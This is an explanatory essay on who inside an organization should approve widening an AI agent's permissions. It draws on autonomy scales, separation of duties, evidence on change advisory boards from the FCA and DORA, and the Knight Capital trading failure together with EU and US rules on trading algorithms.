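# Who inside an organization should be allowed to expand an AI system's authority

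## What it means to expand an AI system's authority, and who could decide

An AI system's authority is what it may do without a person approving each action. This includes the data and software it can access, the money it can spend, and how long it can run before anyone checks its work. Trading programs and aircraft flight controls have acted without such approval for decades. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software, now do so in ordinary offices, where they answer customers, change code and pay bills.

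An expansion of authority is any change that widens what the system may do. A committee may approve it formally, but it can also happen because an engineer changes a setting, a vendor ships a new default, or staff get into the habit of clicking "approve" without reading. In each case, someone in the organization decided on the change or let it happen. It matters who, because the system's mistakes often hurt someone other than the person who benefits from the wider limit.

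### Authority and capability

Capability is what a system is able to do, and it settles less about authority than one might think. A junior accountant may be perfectly able to make a large payment and still need a signature for it. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, start from this parallel. They work at ExxonMobil, and they grade AI agents on two separate five-step scales. On the capability scale, C1 is a model that returns a result when called and C5 is a system that could run an entire operation. On the scale of allowed autonomy, the steps describe what people still do:

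- at A1, a person does the work and calls the agent for single tasks;
- at A2, the agent advises and people act;
- at A3, the agent acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or some other safeguard;
- at A4, people set goals and constraints and no longer watch the steps;
- at A5, people set policy and the agent decides within it.

Capability limits which of these levels are feasible. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and a system that is too risky even at A1 goes back for redesign.

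ExxonMobil lets two AI systems do less than they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is rated C4, but the company keeps it at A3 because unsupervised repairs can corrupt other systems that depend on the data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could act under supervision, but it only advises because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down the well. Both examples come from the company's descriptions of its own practice, which don't compare outcomes. They are evidence that an organization can treat the two scales separately, but not that ExxonMobil chose the right levels.

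Authority has more than one dimension. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's agency, which depends on the tools it can use, from its autonomy, the extent to which its designers let it operate without the user. An agent with dozens of tools that stops to ask before acting has a lot of agency but little autonomy. If it is then allowed to act without asking, its authority expands while its list of tools stays the same, so a reviewer who checks only that list will miss the change.

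Authority that someone granted earlier may no longer be justified. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent that its owners tested under certain assumptions about market volatility and liquidity. If a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the case for letting the agent trade unattended no longer holds, even though the agent hasn't changed. A new model, a new tool or a longer memory can also invalidate an approval, even if the written limits stay the same. On this view, an organization should be as ready to reduce an agent's authority as to expand it.

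Shajari also explains why rules that work for employees may fail for agents. An employee with broad access often holds back out of professional judgment or fear for their job. An organization can't assume that an agent will do the same, so it has to build the limits employees once set for themselves into the system or write them into someone's job description.

### How authority grows

Some expansions of an AI system's authority are easy to recognise. A scheduling assistant that could read calendars gets a new tool and can now send email. A purchasing agent's limit goes from $1,000 to $10,000. Other expansions change how closely people check a system's work or how long it can run. A team might stop requiring a person to approve each code change, or let an agent run overnight when it used to stop after an hour. A new use is the hardest to spot. A system that a company approved for summarising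 customer complaints can end up ranking the employees who appear in them, without any change to its access.

Shajari's definition of "wider" is useful here. Authority *A* lies within authority *B* if *A* is no more permissive than *B* in any dimension. It follows that *B* allows every request that *A* allows:

{requests *A* allows} ⊆ {requests *B* allows}

A change expands an AI system's authority if the system can do everything it could before and more. But many changes widen authority in one dimension and narrow it in another, such as raising a spending limit while reducing access to customer records. There is then no overall answer to whether the system has more authority. The proposer can truthfully describe such a change as a tightening, so a reviewer needs to look at each dimension separately.

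A system's default permissions determine much of its authority before anyone decides whether to expand it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that systems deny access unless someone has granted it. If the list of permissions contains a mistake, the system usually refuses a user, who then complains. If the system instead allows everything except what is on a list of prohibitions, a mistake lets someone in and may go unnoticed. An AI agent that inherits all of its user's access, except for a few forbidden actions, has this second, riskier design.

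### The people and their decision rights

A decision right is the recognised power to approve, refuse or revoke something on the organization's behalf. Several people could plausibly hold this right over an AI system's authority, and they differ in what they know and what they stand to gain or lose.

The user works with the system every day, knows where it goes wrong, and saves time when it asks for approval less often. The builder, who may be an in-house engineer or an outside vendor, understands how it fails but usually wants people to use it. The business owner, the manager whose targets and budget the system serves, knows best what the work is worth and tends to gain most from expanding the system's authority. A security or risk reviewer gains little from approving an expansion and takes some of the blame if the decision is bad, which can bias the reviewer towards refusing. Internal auditors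 check afterwards whether everyone followed the rules. The chief executive can settle disputes among them, but mostly sees summaries and is accountable for revenue. The board oversees the chief executive and can set limits for whole classes of decisions, but meets too seldom to rule on each one.

These people can be involved in a decision in very different ways. An adviser gives an opinion, which the decision-maker may ignore. An approver has to say yes before a change goes ahead. Someone with a veto can stop a change, but it goes ahead if they say nothing. So when a reviewer is overworked, an approval right leads to delay, while a veto leads to expansions that nobody examined. A senior person's decision to override the reviewer can reduce either right to advice, although if the organization keeps a record, it at least shows who made the decision.

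Revoking authority is hard because people already depend on the system. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that letting someone finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off at once may do serious damage. Shajari adds that revocation can also fail for technical reasons. If a firm cuts a trading agent's limit while an approved order waits in a queue, the order will go through under the old limit unless the software checks again at execution.

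There is a good case for letting more people revoke an AI system's authority than approve it. An unnecessary stop typically wastes some hours of work, while a wrong approval can keep costing money until somebody catches it. Approvals can also expire, so that the people who want the authority have to ask for it again. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on access control for agents, lists forms of delegation that expire on a date, hold only under stated conditions, or need several people to agree.

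The right to change these rules is a decision right too. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a user named O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could ever read a certain file, one must check whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change the access list, and whether O'Hara can change who may change it. Similarly, an engineer who has no right to raise an agent's limit can still raise it if they control the permissions system. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) extends the point to agents that hand work to other agents, and proposes "meta-permissions" to govern which permissions an agent may pass on.

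The person with the formal right to make a decision may not control it in practice. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority from real authority, which, as *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises it, goes to whoever controls information and initiative. If a committee sees only the test results that the builder chose to present, the builder has already made much of the decision. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) gives a plausible hypothetical example in which a consumer-goods company sets up an agent to pre-approve discounts according to the company's documented roles. The person whose judgment everyone relies on has no formal role, so the agent has no information about them.

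Someone responsible for a result must answer for it when it goes wrong, but may not have the power to change it. A support supervisor may have to explain every mistaken refund without being able to lower the AI agent's refund limit, while the engineer who can lower it never hears from a customer. The supervisor can then only take the blame, and the engineer has little reason to set the limit carefully.

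### Separation of duties

Separation of duties, an old safeguard against giving one person too much power, is the rule that no one person can both make a change and approve it. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar principle, "separation of privilege", and credited the observation to R. Needham in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key because different people can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons.

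In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that the military worried chiefly about secrets getting out, while companies worried more about fraud and error in their records. Bookkeepers already guarded against these by having one employee order goods, another record their arrival and a third authorise payment, so an employee who invents an order can't also invent the delivery. Clark and Wilson applied this to software with the rule that whoever certifies a procedure as sound may not also run it. For an AI agent, the rule would stop a manager who uses a higher limit from certifying that the agent is ready for it.

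The current American version is AC-5, a control in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An organization must identify and document the duties that need separating, and set access rights to match. NIST adds that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit of it. The organization chooses which duties to separate, so a company can comply with AC-5 without considering who may widen an agent's authority. NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI, and the proposed use cases include single agents and groups of agents. The project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order changed the government's term for AI.

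Separation of duties works well against one dishonest person and against many honest mistakes. NIST says it reduces the risk of malicious activity "without collusion", but two people who agree to cheat can still do so. Even without an agreement, if the engineer who builds an expansion and the manager who approves it both earn a bonus when it launches, they share a motive to let it through. Commercial pressure from revenue, deadlines, competitors or targets can affect a whole chain of approvers at once.

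Careless approval is probably the more common weakness. The approver assumes the proposer has tested the change, and the proposer assumes the approver will catch whatever the tests missed. The recorded approval then documents a check that nobody made. Software departments have tried to guard against this with change advisory boards, which are committees from outside the team making the change. Bank regulators have tried to do so by demanding "effective challenge", which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to alter the outcome.

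Many large organizations arrange these roles by the "three lines" model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. The first line is the business itself, which delivers the product and manages the associated risks. The second line consists of specialists in areas such as risk, compliance and security, who support and challenge the business. The IIA describes this line as "never fully independent from management". The third line, internal audit, reports to the board and stays out of management decisions to protect its independence. An auditor who approved an agent's new limit could not afterwards give an independent opinion on it. The IIA replaced the model's text in July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*) but kept its core structure (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*). *The Three Lines in 2026*, a commentary from the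 risk-software vendor Protecht, summarizes the model as a first line that decides, a second that improves the decisions and a third that gives assurance about how people make them. If an organization adds no further rules, the part of it that gains most from expanding an AI system's authority also makes that decision, and the risk specialists cannot veto it.

### A refund agent in three steps

A hypothetical online retailer gets 10,000 refund requests a month. At first, its AI customer-service agent only drafts replies, which an employee checks and sends. Later, the agent pays refunds of up to $50 by itself, then up to $500. If it won't pay a refund, it passes the request to a person.

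| What the agent may do | Who benefits | Who bears the loss | Who could judge the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft refunds for an employee to send | Support staff, who type less | The retailer, and the employee who approved a bad draft | Support staff, who see each draft beside the customer's message |
| Pay up to $50 without review | The support manager, whose staffing costs fall; customers, who get paid at once | The refund budget, which the finance department runs | Finance, if someone checks a sample of payments |
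| Pay up to $500 without review | The support manager again; also any fraudster who discovers the limit | The refund budget, in larger sums; honest customers, if fraud leads to stricter rules | Finance together with fraud specialists |

Suppose checking a draft costs $1 of an employee's time, and without the check the agent wrongly pays 2% of requests, mistakes an employee would have caught. The retailer receives 7,000 requests a month for $50 or less, averaging $30. Dropping the check on these saves $7,000 and loses 140 × $30 = $4,200, so the retailer gains $2,800. Another 2,500 requests fall between $50 and $500 and average $200. Dropping the check on these saves $2,500 but loses 50 × $200 = $10,000, so the retailer loses $7,500.

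The agent is equally accurate in both ranges, but the first expansion makes money and the second loses $7,500 a month. The support manager may never notice, because the manager's own budget shows a saving both times and the losses appear in finance.

A higher limit also requires stronger evidence. Dropping the check saves money only while the error rate multiplied by the average refund stays below $1, which means an error rate under about 3.3% for the small refunds and under 0.5% for the larger ones. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a reviewer who finds no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. So about 90 clean cases would support the $50 limit, and about 600, drawn from the larger requests, would support the $500 limit. Even these samples might mislead, since a $500 payment that no person reviews will attract fraud that didn't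 exist when the retailer collected them.

Who collects the evidence matters too. At the drafting stage, the natural measure is how often employees send the agent's draft unchanged. A figure of 99% could mean that the agent is excellent or that employees have stopped reading the drafts, and the retailer could find out which by inserting some drafts it knows are wrong. Once the agent pays customers on its own, the retailer loses even this measure. Customers who get too much money rarely complain, so the retailer learns very little from a month without complaints.

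The drafting agent is at A2 on the ExxonMobil scale. If it paid $50 on its own, it could still count as A3, provided that the retailer caps the daily total or can recover mistaken payments. Without such safeguards, the agent has moved to A4, even if the retailer labels it differently.

The same five questions apply to the retailer and to any other organization that widens what an automated system may do:

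1. Who proposes the expansion? Here it is the support manager, who also chooses which results to present.
2. Who can refuse it? Finance can, if its approval is a condition of the change. If finance merely receives a copy of the plan, nobody outside the support department can.
3. Who gains from a yes? Bonuses and targets count here along with budgets, and so does any stake that the person with the power to refuse has in the launch.
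4. What evidence is required? The retailer needs to settle this before the results come in, and separately for each new limit.
5. Who can revoke the authority? Someone on shift has to be able to set the limit back to zero on a Saturday night, without first getting permission from the manager who asked for the increase.

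## Change advisory boards in software operations

Companies that run large computer systems faced a similar problem long before AI agents. The engineer who wants to change a live payment system usually understands the change best, but if it goes wrong, customers can't pay and other teams have to help fix it. Many companies therefore send risky changes to a committee outside the engineer's team, called a change advisory board (CAB).

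Change advisory boards became standard practice through ITIL, a library of guidance on running IT services that the British government began in the 1980s. The best-known data on whether they prevent harm come from Britain's financial regulator and from DORA, a research programme now owned by Google.

### From request to review

The details vary between companies, but a change typically goes through these steps:

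1. The team files a request that describes the change, the systems it affects and how to undo it.
2. Someone rates the risk. The usual categories, which EDUCAUSE's *IT Change Management* (2018) lists for universities, are standard, normal and emergency. The board approves a type of standard change once, and after that nobody needs permission for each instance.
3. Reviewers examine normal changes, and look harder at the riskier ones.
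4. The board decides. In the software that Serena's *Change Advisory Boards and Approvals* documents, each member chosen for the request approves it, rejects it or suggests a delay.
5. The team makes the change, and afterwards somebody checks whether it worked.

A smaller group quickly approves an emergency change, such as a patch for a critical security hole. Under the procedure in *Change Enablement*, from the American university Metro State, staff complete the documentation and the full review later.

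A change advisory board usually has to approve a change before it goes ahead, even though it is called advisory. But Serena's software lets the change manager, who runs the process, override the vote if members disagree or are unavailable.

Many companies came to believe that ITIL required every change to go before a change advisory board. ITIL 4, released in 2019, instead uses the term "change authority" for the person or group who authorises a particular type of change. BMC, a software vendor, lists teams, supervisors, chief executives, customers and regulators as possible change authorities. Atlassian's *Roles and responsibilities* notes that a fellow developer can also be one. A board may still decide on the changes that could do the most damage.

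This gives a lot of power to whoever rates the risk, because the rating determines who approves the change. A team that wants to avoid the board can describe its change as routine.

### A million changes at British financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, examined about a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019. It also used questionnaires and workshops, and published the results in *Implementing Technology Change* (2021).

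According to Out-Law News' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*, 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, as did 3.8% of major changes and 1.5% of emergency changes. Changes caused 13,767 incidents in total, and 14% of these, around 80 per firm, affected customers. Changes caused 7.4% of all incidents that customers noticed but 24% of the high-severity ones, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons reports in *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021).

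Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none all year, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The FCA doubted that such boards gave much assurance. Most respondents to the FCA's questions were confident that they could assess major changes, but Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) suggests that they were overconfident and describes what the boards did as "rubber-stamping".

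The boards' workload may explain some of it. Major changes caused about 2,600 incidents at a rate of 3.8%, which implies roughly 68,000 major changes. The per-firm figures imply a sample of about two dozen firms, so the average firm made around 55 major changes a week. A single board that met for two hours a week would have had about two minutes to review each one.

The FCA also suggested a more favourable interpretation, in which the boards act as "flight control". An air traffic controller rarely forbids a plane to land but does keep two planes off the same runway. Software departments need similar coordination. *Implementing Technology Change* (Moyle, Traill and Tyndall, 2021), a commentary on the review, points out that the most consistent threat to a successful change was its dependence on other projects. A board that moves a database upgrade away from payday may well have prevented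 a failure, even though it will record the change as approved.

Emergency changes get the least review beforehand, yet they failed slightly less often than the average change. This doesn't show that review is useless. The FCA wasn't sure of the reason, and speculated that people are more alert to risk in an emergency or that an incident is already open. If an incident is already open, the lower failure rate may partly reflect how failures are recorded, because engineers still working on the original incident may not log a new one when a fix fails.

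The FCA also found fewer incidents at firms whose arrangements for governing change were more than a year old, and at firms that released software often and worked in small batches. Firms that depended on old systems had more failed changes. Moyle and colleagues note that many of these traits go together, so the FCA's figures can't show how much any one of them contributed, including boards or settled rules.

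### How many failures a board could stop

Suppose 3.8% of major changes would fail without review, or 38 out of 1,000. A board that rejected 100 of the 1,000 at random would prevent about four failures. To prevent 19, half the total, it would need 19 of the 100 changes it rejected to be ones that would have failed, five times as many as expected by chance.

More generally, suppose a board refuses a share *r* of all changes, and the changes it refuses are *L* times as likely to fail as the average one. Then

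share of failures prevented = *r* × *L*

Halving the failures requires an *L* of 5 if the board refuses 10% of changes, and an *L* of 25 if it refuses 2%. At the 2% rate, 19 of the board's 20 refusals have to be right. If the board never refuses a change, even expert members can't prevent failures by refusal.

A reviewer who notices that a change has no tests and can't be rolled back could plausibly pick out failures five times better than chance. But the board would also delay 81 harmless changes to stop those 19 failures, a little over four for each. Preventing a failure is worth that delay if it would take down a bank's payments for a day, but not if it would only misalign a button.

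The assumption behind this arithmetic is doubtful, because the FCA's 3.8% presumably covers only changes that went ahead, and so already reflects the boards' screening. If a board refuses 100 changes out of 1,000 and 3.8% of the other 900 fail, there are 34 failures. The board would have prevented only about four more if the refused changes had the same failure rate, but 50 if half of them would have failed. Nobody can tell from the records how many it prevented, because the refused changes were never made.

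A low refusal rate may also mean that weak requests never reach a vote. Teams may test more thoroughly because they expect questions, and a change manager can send a poor request back before the meeting. At the meeting, the board has milder options than refusal. In *Change Authority Board Membership* (2025), a discussion on a forum for ServiceNow software users, one participant describes a 300-member board that approves changes conditionally until someone answers the open questions. This delays some changes, but a count of refusals would miss them.

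A company could settle the matter itself with a trial that sends a random half of its major changes to the board and the other half to colleagues of whoever wrote the change. It would need about 1,200 changes in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 3.8% to 1.9% by the usual statistical standards. The average firm in the FCA's sample made that many major changes in under a year. Neither the FCA nor DORA ran such a trial.

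### What DORA's surveys found

DORA, short for DevOps Research and Assessment, asks software professionals about their own teams and looks for practices that go with good results. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim presented its early findings in their book *Accelerate* (2018), which used surveys from 2014 to 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. They compared four arrangements:

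- an outside manager or board approves every change to live systems;
- only high-risk changes need approval;
- members of the team review each other's changes;
- nobody has to approve anything.

Teams that needed outside approval released software less often, took longer to get finished code into use and recovered more slowly from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. The book calls outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". But according to the chapter summary in the study notes *Management Practices for Software*, requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance. That arrangement is close to what ITIL 4 recommends, and the book's data give no reason to abandon it.

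DORA studied the question again in *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), with almost 1,000 new respondents. People whose organization required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA again found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. It did find support for the idea that approval could cause failures by slowing releases, which leads teams to save up their changes and release them in larger batches that carry more risk and do more damage when they fail.

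Change approval can cause excessive delays. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a manager at Morgan Stanley who said an engineer there needed 81 steps to create and approve the paperwork for a single line of code. One co-author runs a company that sells tools for tracking software changes and another leads DORA, so neither is neutral, but the complaint is familiar.

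The finding about failures is weaker. DORA's respondents report the share of their changes that fail by choosing one of six bands, and the best band runs from 0 to 15%. The FCA's rates of 1.6% and 3.8% both fall inside it. If a board cut a bank's failure rate from 3.8% to 1.9%, the bank's engineers would still give the same answer. DORA's data are therefore somewhat informative about teams whose changes fail half the time, but provide very little evidence on whether a board helps a firm whose changes already rarely fail.

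The figure of 2.6 has a different problem, which is that part of it only reflects the time approval takes. DORA sorts teams into performance groups by four measures, and two of them measure speed: how often a team releases and how long a change takes to go live. Waiting for a board makes a team slower almost by definition.

Cause and effect could also run the other way. DORA observes that organizations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, so teams with a history of failures would be more likely to have a board, even if the board helped somewhat. DORA controlled for industry, company size and respondents' experience, but a survey at a single point in time can't show whether the failures or the board came first.

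The survey recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass it on, so the sample leans towards people who know DevOps, a movement that favours frequent, automated releases. Toby Weston, an engineer who helped run the survey at Deutsche Bank, writes in the Team Topologies article that less mature teams may overestimate their abilities while experienced ones judge themselves more harshly.

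All this leaves DORA with good evidence that outside approval slows work down and much thinner evidence that it fails to prevent harm.

### Peer review and tests

DORA prefers to have a second team member approve each change before it is merged into the main codebase. This satisfies separation of duties, and the development platform records who approved what. A teammate also knows the code far better than a committee does, and can object while the author still remembers why they wrote it that way. Automated tests then catch errors that both people missed.

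Some limits can bind both the person who wrote a change and the person who reviews it. DORA gives the example of a check that blocks any change that would raise computing costs above a set threshold, even if a colleague has approved it. In its current guidance, DORA also recommends that teams flag high-risk changes early and give them extra scrutiny.

Peer review has a weakness that a board lacks, because the reviewer usually shares the author's deadline and manager and will soon want a quick approval in return. The FCA was also less enthusiastic about peer review than DORA is. It found that firms relied heavily on it and on manual testing, and warned that both are prone to human error. Much of the safety in DORA's alternative probably comes from automated tests, so a team that drops its board without writing them is only removing a check.

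AI has strained this arrangement. DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people for *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) and estimated that AI use increases both the amount of software teams deliver and its instability, meaning failed releases and unplanned repairs. These results concern AI use in general and don't compare ways of approving changes. But in the talk *AI is an Amplifier* (2026), DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, described code review as one of the bottlenecks that managers need to get past.

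LinearB, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams, reports in *AI in software development* that code from AI agents waits 17.6 hours for a reviewer, compared with 3.4 hours for code that people wrote unaided. Within 30 days, 32.7% of the AI submissions are merged into the main code, compared with 84.4% of the unaided ones. Some of the rest may be duplicates or abandoned experiments, but reviewers seem to be rejecting much of the AI work. By that measure, they are much stricter than the FCA's boards.

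Other reviewers have stopped checking some changes altogether. Nijat's *PR Review Time Is Up 441%* reports secondhand that, in telemetry from 22,000 developers, the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31%. Without the starting figure, it's hard to know how common this is. Still, it is a clear case of authority expanding by habit, since the team's rule requires a person to check the code, but the AI tool's work goes in unchecked because everyone is busy.

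AI helped Spotify more than double its monthly code changes, and the company revised its testing, monitoring and ability to undo changes (InfoQ, *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development*, 2026). Amazon reportedly added senior sign-off. Many teams let AI do some of the reviewing, and Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's figure that more than one in five reviews on its platform involves an agent. This saves time, but a model that reviews its own changes can miss the same problems it missed when writing them.

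### When the change is a wider permission

Faulty code often causes a visible failure within hours, such as a page that stops loading, and the team restores the old version. DORA's and the FCA's measures both depend on failures of this kind. A wider permission for an AI agent can go live without a fault and still be a mistake. If the retailer in the earlier example raises its refund agent's limit to $500, nothing breaks that day, and reversing the setting months later won't recover the money lost. DORA's case for lighter approval rests partly on quick detection and repair, so it is weaker for AI permissions.

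In peer review, a second engineer can confirm that the new limit reads $500 rather than $5,000 and that it applies only to refunds, but finance and the fraud specialists should judge whether $500 is a sensible limit. Even DORA, which wants CABs to stop inspecting individual code changes, wants them to weigh in on large trade-offs that need sign-off from higher up, such as "the decision between time-to-market and business risk". Letting an agent pay out ten times as much without review is such a trade-off, even if the engineer only has to edit one line.

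A company can reserve its change advisory board for the largest expansions of an agent's authority. It can keep its agents' permissions in a file that records each edit, and have software compare the new version with the old. An edit that narrows an agent's authority needs only a colleague's approval, while a smaller edit that widens it in any dimension goes to someone outside the team. This approach applies DORA's cost threshold to authority. It works only if people can't bypass the file, so the system also has to check permissions when the agent acts. A post on Google Cloud's blog describes a policy engine that verifies permission before an agent uses any tool.

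Standard changes need more care. Suppose the retailer's board agrees that anyone may raise the refund limit by $10 as a routine adjustment. Forty-five such adjustments would take the limit from $50 to $500 without the board seeing any of them. Each new limit therefore has to be compared with the last one that somebody properly examined.

Some expansions of an AI agent's authority happen without anyone requesting them. The agent's vendor can replace the underlying model or switch on a new tool overnight. Most of the firms in the FCA's sample failed to track changes their suppliers made, although 18% of the IT failures reported to the FCA that year came from third parties and 22% came from changes. Participants in the FCA's workshops suggested contracts that spell out how suppliers communicate changes. A company buying an agent could go further and have new tools stay off until someone at the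 company turns them on.

The emergency route is useful mainly for cutting an agent's authority at once and explaining later. Sometimes an emergency is also a reason to give an agent more access, for instance to restart servers faster than the night shift can. An emergency patch often stays in place permanently after review, but emergency access for an agent is safer with an expiry time, so that it ends the next morning unless the usual approver signs off.

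## Trading algorithms: Knight Capital and the rules on who may authorise deployment

Financial regulators set some of the rules on who approves changes to a firm's automated systems. In the EU, a designated person at a trading firm must authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. In the United States, the chief executive must certify the firm's controls once a year. The American rule was already in force in August 2012, when Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of a botched software release.

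### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, SMARS, received orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges without a person approving each one.

In its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traces the loss to Power Peg, a SMARS function that Knight stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on. Nobody had decided to expand the program's authority in this way, and the change went unnoticed for seven years.

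In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for small investors' orders. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once activated the old code. They installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the omission.

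When the programme opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and having sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others that it didn't own. Its final loss averaged roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

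Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but staff didn't generally read messages of that type. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced. Senior staff saw the shares building up on a monitoring screen, which didn't show the limits. SMARS stayed connected to the market while the technology team looked for the fault. During the search, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

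The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the failure. A manager asked to approve the new code might well have done so, and rightly, because it worked. The mistake came later, during installation, so someone also needed to compare what was running on the eight servers with what Knight had meant to install.

Knight also hadn't told its technology staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. If the loss built up evenly, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million.

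### What the American rule requires

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and it began to apply in July 2011. Brokers must have controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital limits and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. SEC staff explain that, with limited exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A client or software vendor therefore shouldn't be able to loosen them. But FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a set of findings from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists firms that let an outside trading venue set their limits. FINRA also looks at whether firms reverse temporary changes to a limit.

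*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires a broker to review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive to certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. This makes the chief executive answerable for the controls as a whole, but it doesn't require them to approve any particular release. An annual certificate also offers little protection against a bad installation months later.

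Knight's certificate stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that it complied. The SEC found that this was a drafting error the chief executive hadn't noticed. Eight senior employees had signed a supporting report with a similar error. All nine believed that Knight complied, but the reviews they relied on had never covered the possibility that SMARS might malfunction.

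Knight's procedures also required a senior member of the business unit to approve the control staff's reviews of that unit's systems. A compliance analyst looked over the work twice a year, but the approval requirement still gave the people under review a say in the result, which is close to the opposite of separation of duties. In October 2013, the SEC announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. It was the first enforcement action under the rule.

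### The EU's named approver

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) goes into more detail about who decides. Its main provisions on decision rights are:

- Article 5(2): "a person designated by the senior management" must authorise "the deployment or substantial update" of a trading system, algorithm or strategy.
- Article 5(7): the firm must record when each material change was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it.
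- Article 1(c): there must be "a separation of tasks and responsibilities" between trading desks and supporting functions such as risk control and compliance, "to ensure that unauthorised trading activity cannot be concealed".
- Article 12(1): the firm needs a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" in an emergency.
- Article 15(6): if the firm wants to submit an order that its controls have blocked, the risk management function must verify the request and a designated individual must authorise it. This may happen only for "a specific trade on a temporary basis and in exceptional circumstances".

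These provisions appear unchanged since 2017. Britain kept the European Commission's regulation when it left the EU, and the official British text of Articles 5 to 17, current to 10 January 2026, has the original wording, though it omits any amendments British regulators make through separate instruments. In the EU, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) treats the same articles as current law in its non-binding guidance, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

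Article 5(2) has two advantages over an annual certificate. The approver has to make the decision at the time the software changes, and everyone knows afterwards who approved it, so that person can't blame a committee.

But the regulation doesn't require the approver to be independent. Under Article 5, senior management could choose the head of the trading desk, whose bonus may depend on the algorithm. The firm has to record who made a change and who approved it, but Article 5 doesn't require them to be different people. The regulation is stricter about monitoring. Article 16(2) requires both the trader and a risk function that is "not hierarchically dependent on the trader" to watch the algorithm in real time. ESMA adds that the head of a trading desk doesn't count as independent of its traders, and that an IT department lacks the power to challenge them.

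The regulation therefore requires more independence for letting through a single blocked order than for launching an algorithm. This makes some sense, because a new algorithm still has to trade within the firm's limits, while a blocked order would break them. Under this approach, the business can decide which algorithms to run as long as it can't also decide how much they may risk. ESMA wants risk and compliance staff to help set the limits. It says traders shouldn't be able to override an absolute limit, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first reviewed that limit. Traders also shouldn't be able to get around it by splitting an order into smaller ones.

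### Who can stop the algorithm

Article 2(2) of the EU rules requires compliance staff to have either direct access to the kill function or constant contact with someone who has it. A firm can therefore leave the kill function with its traders, provided that compliance staff can always reach them. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so a five-minute argument over the phone would have cost it about $50 million.

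Cancelling unexecuted orders also wouldn't have been enough at Knight, because SMARS kept generating new ones and most of the damage came from trades that had already gone through. Someone had to shut down the program. The regulation requires firms to plan for such a shutdown and to carry it out without creating disorder in the market.

Article 15(3) relies less on people because it requires a trading system to disable itself after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated staff member turns it back on. A limit like this could have stopped Power Peg early, even if no one at Knight had been watching. ESMA now also expects firms to check the running total of the small orders against the customer's original order, a check that Power Peg lost in 2005.

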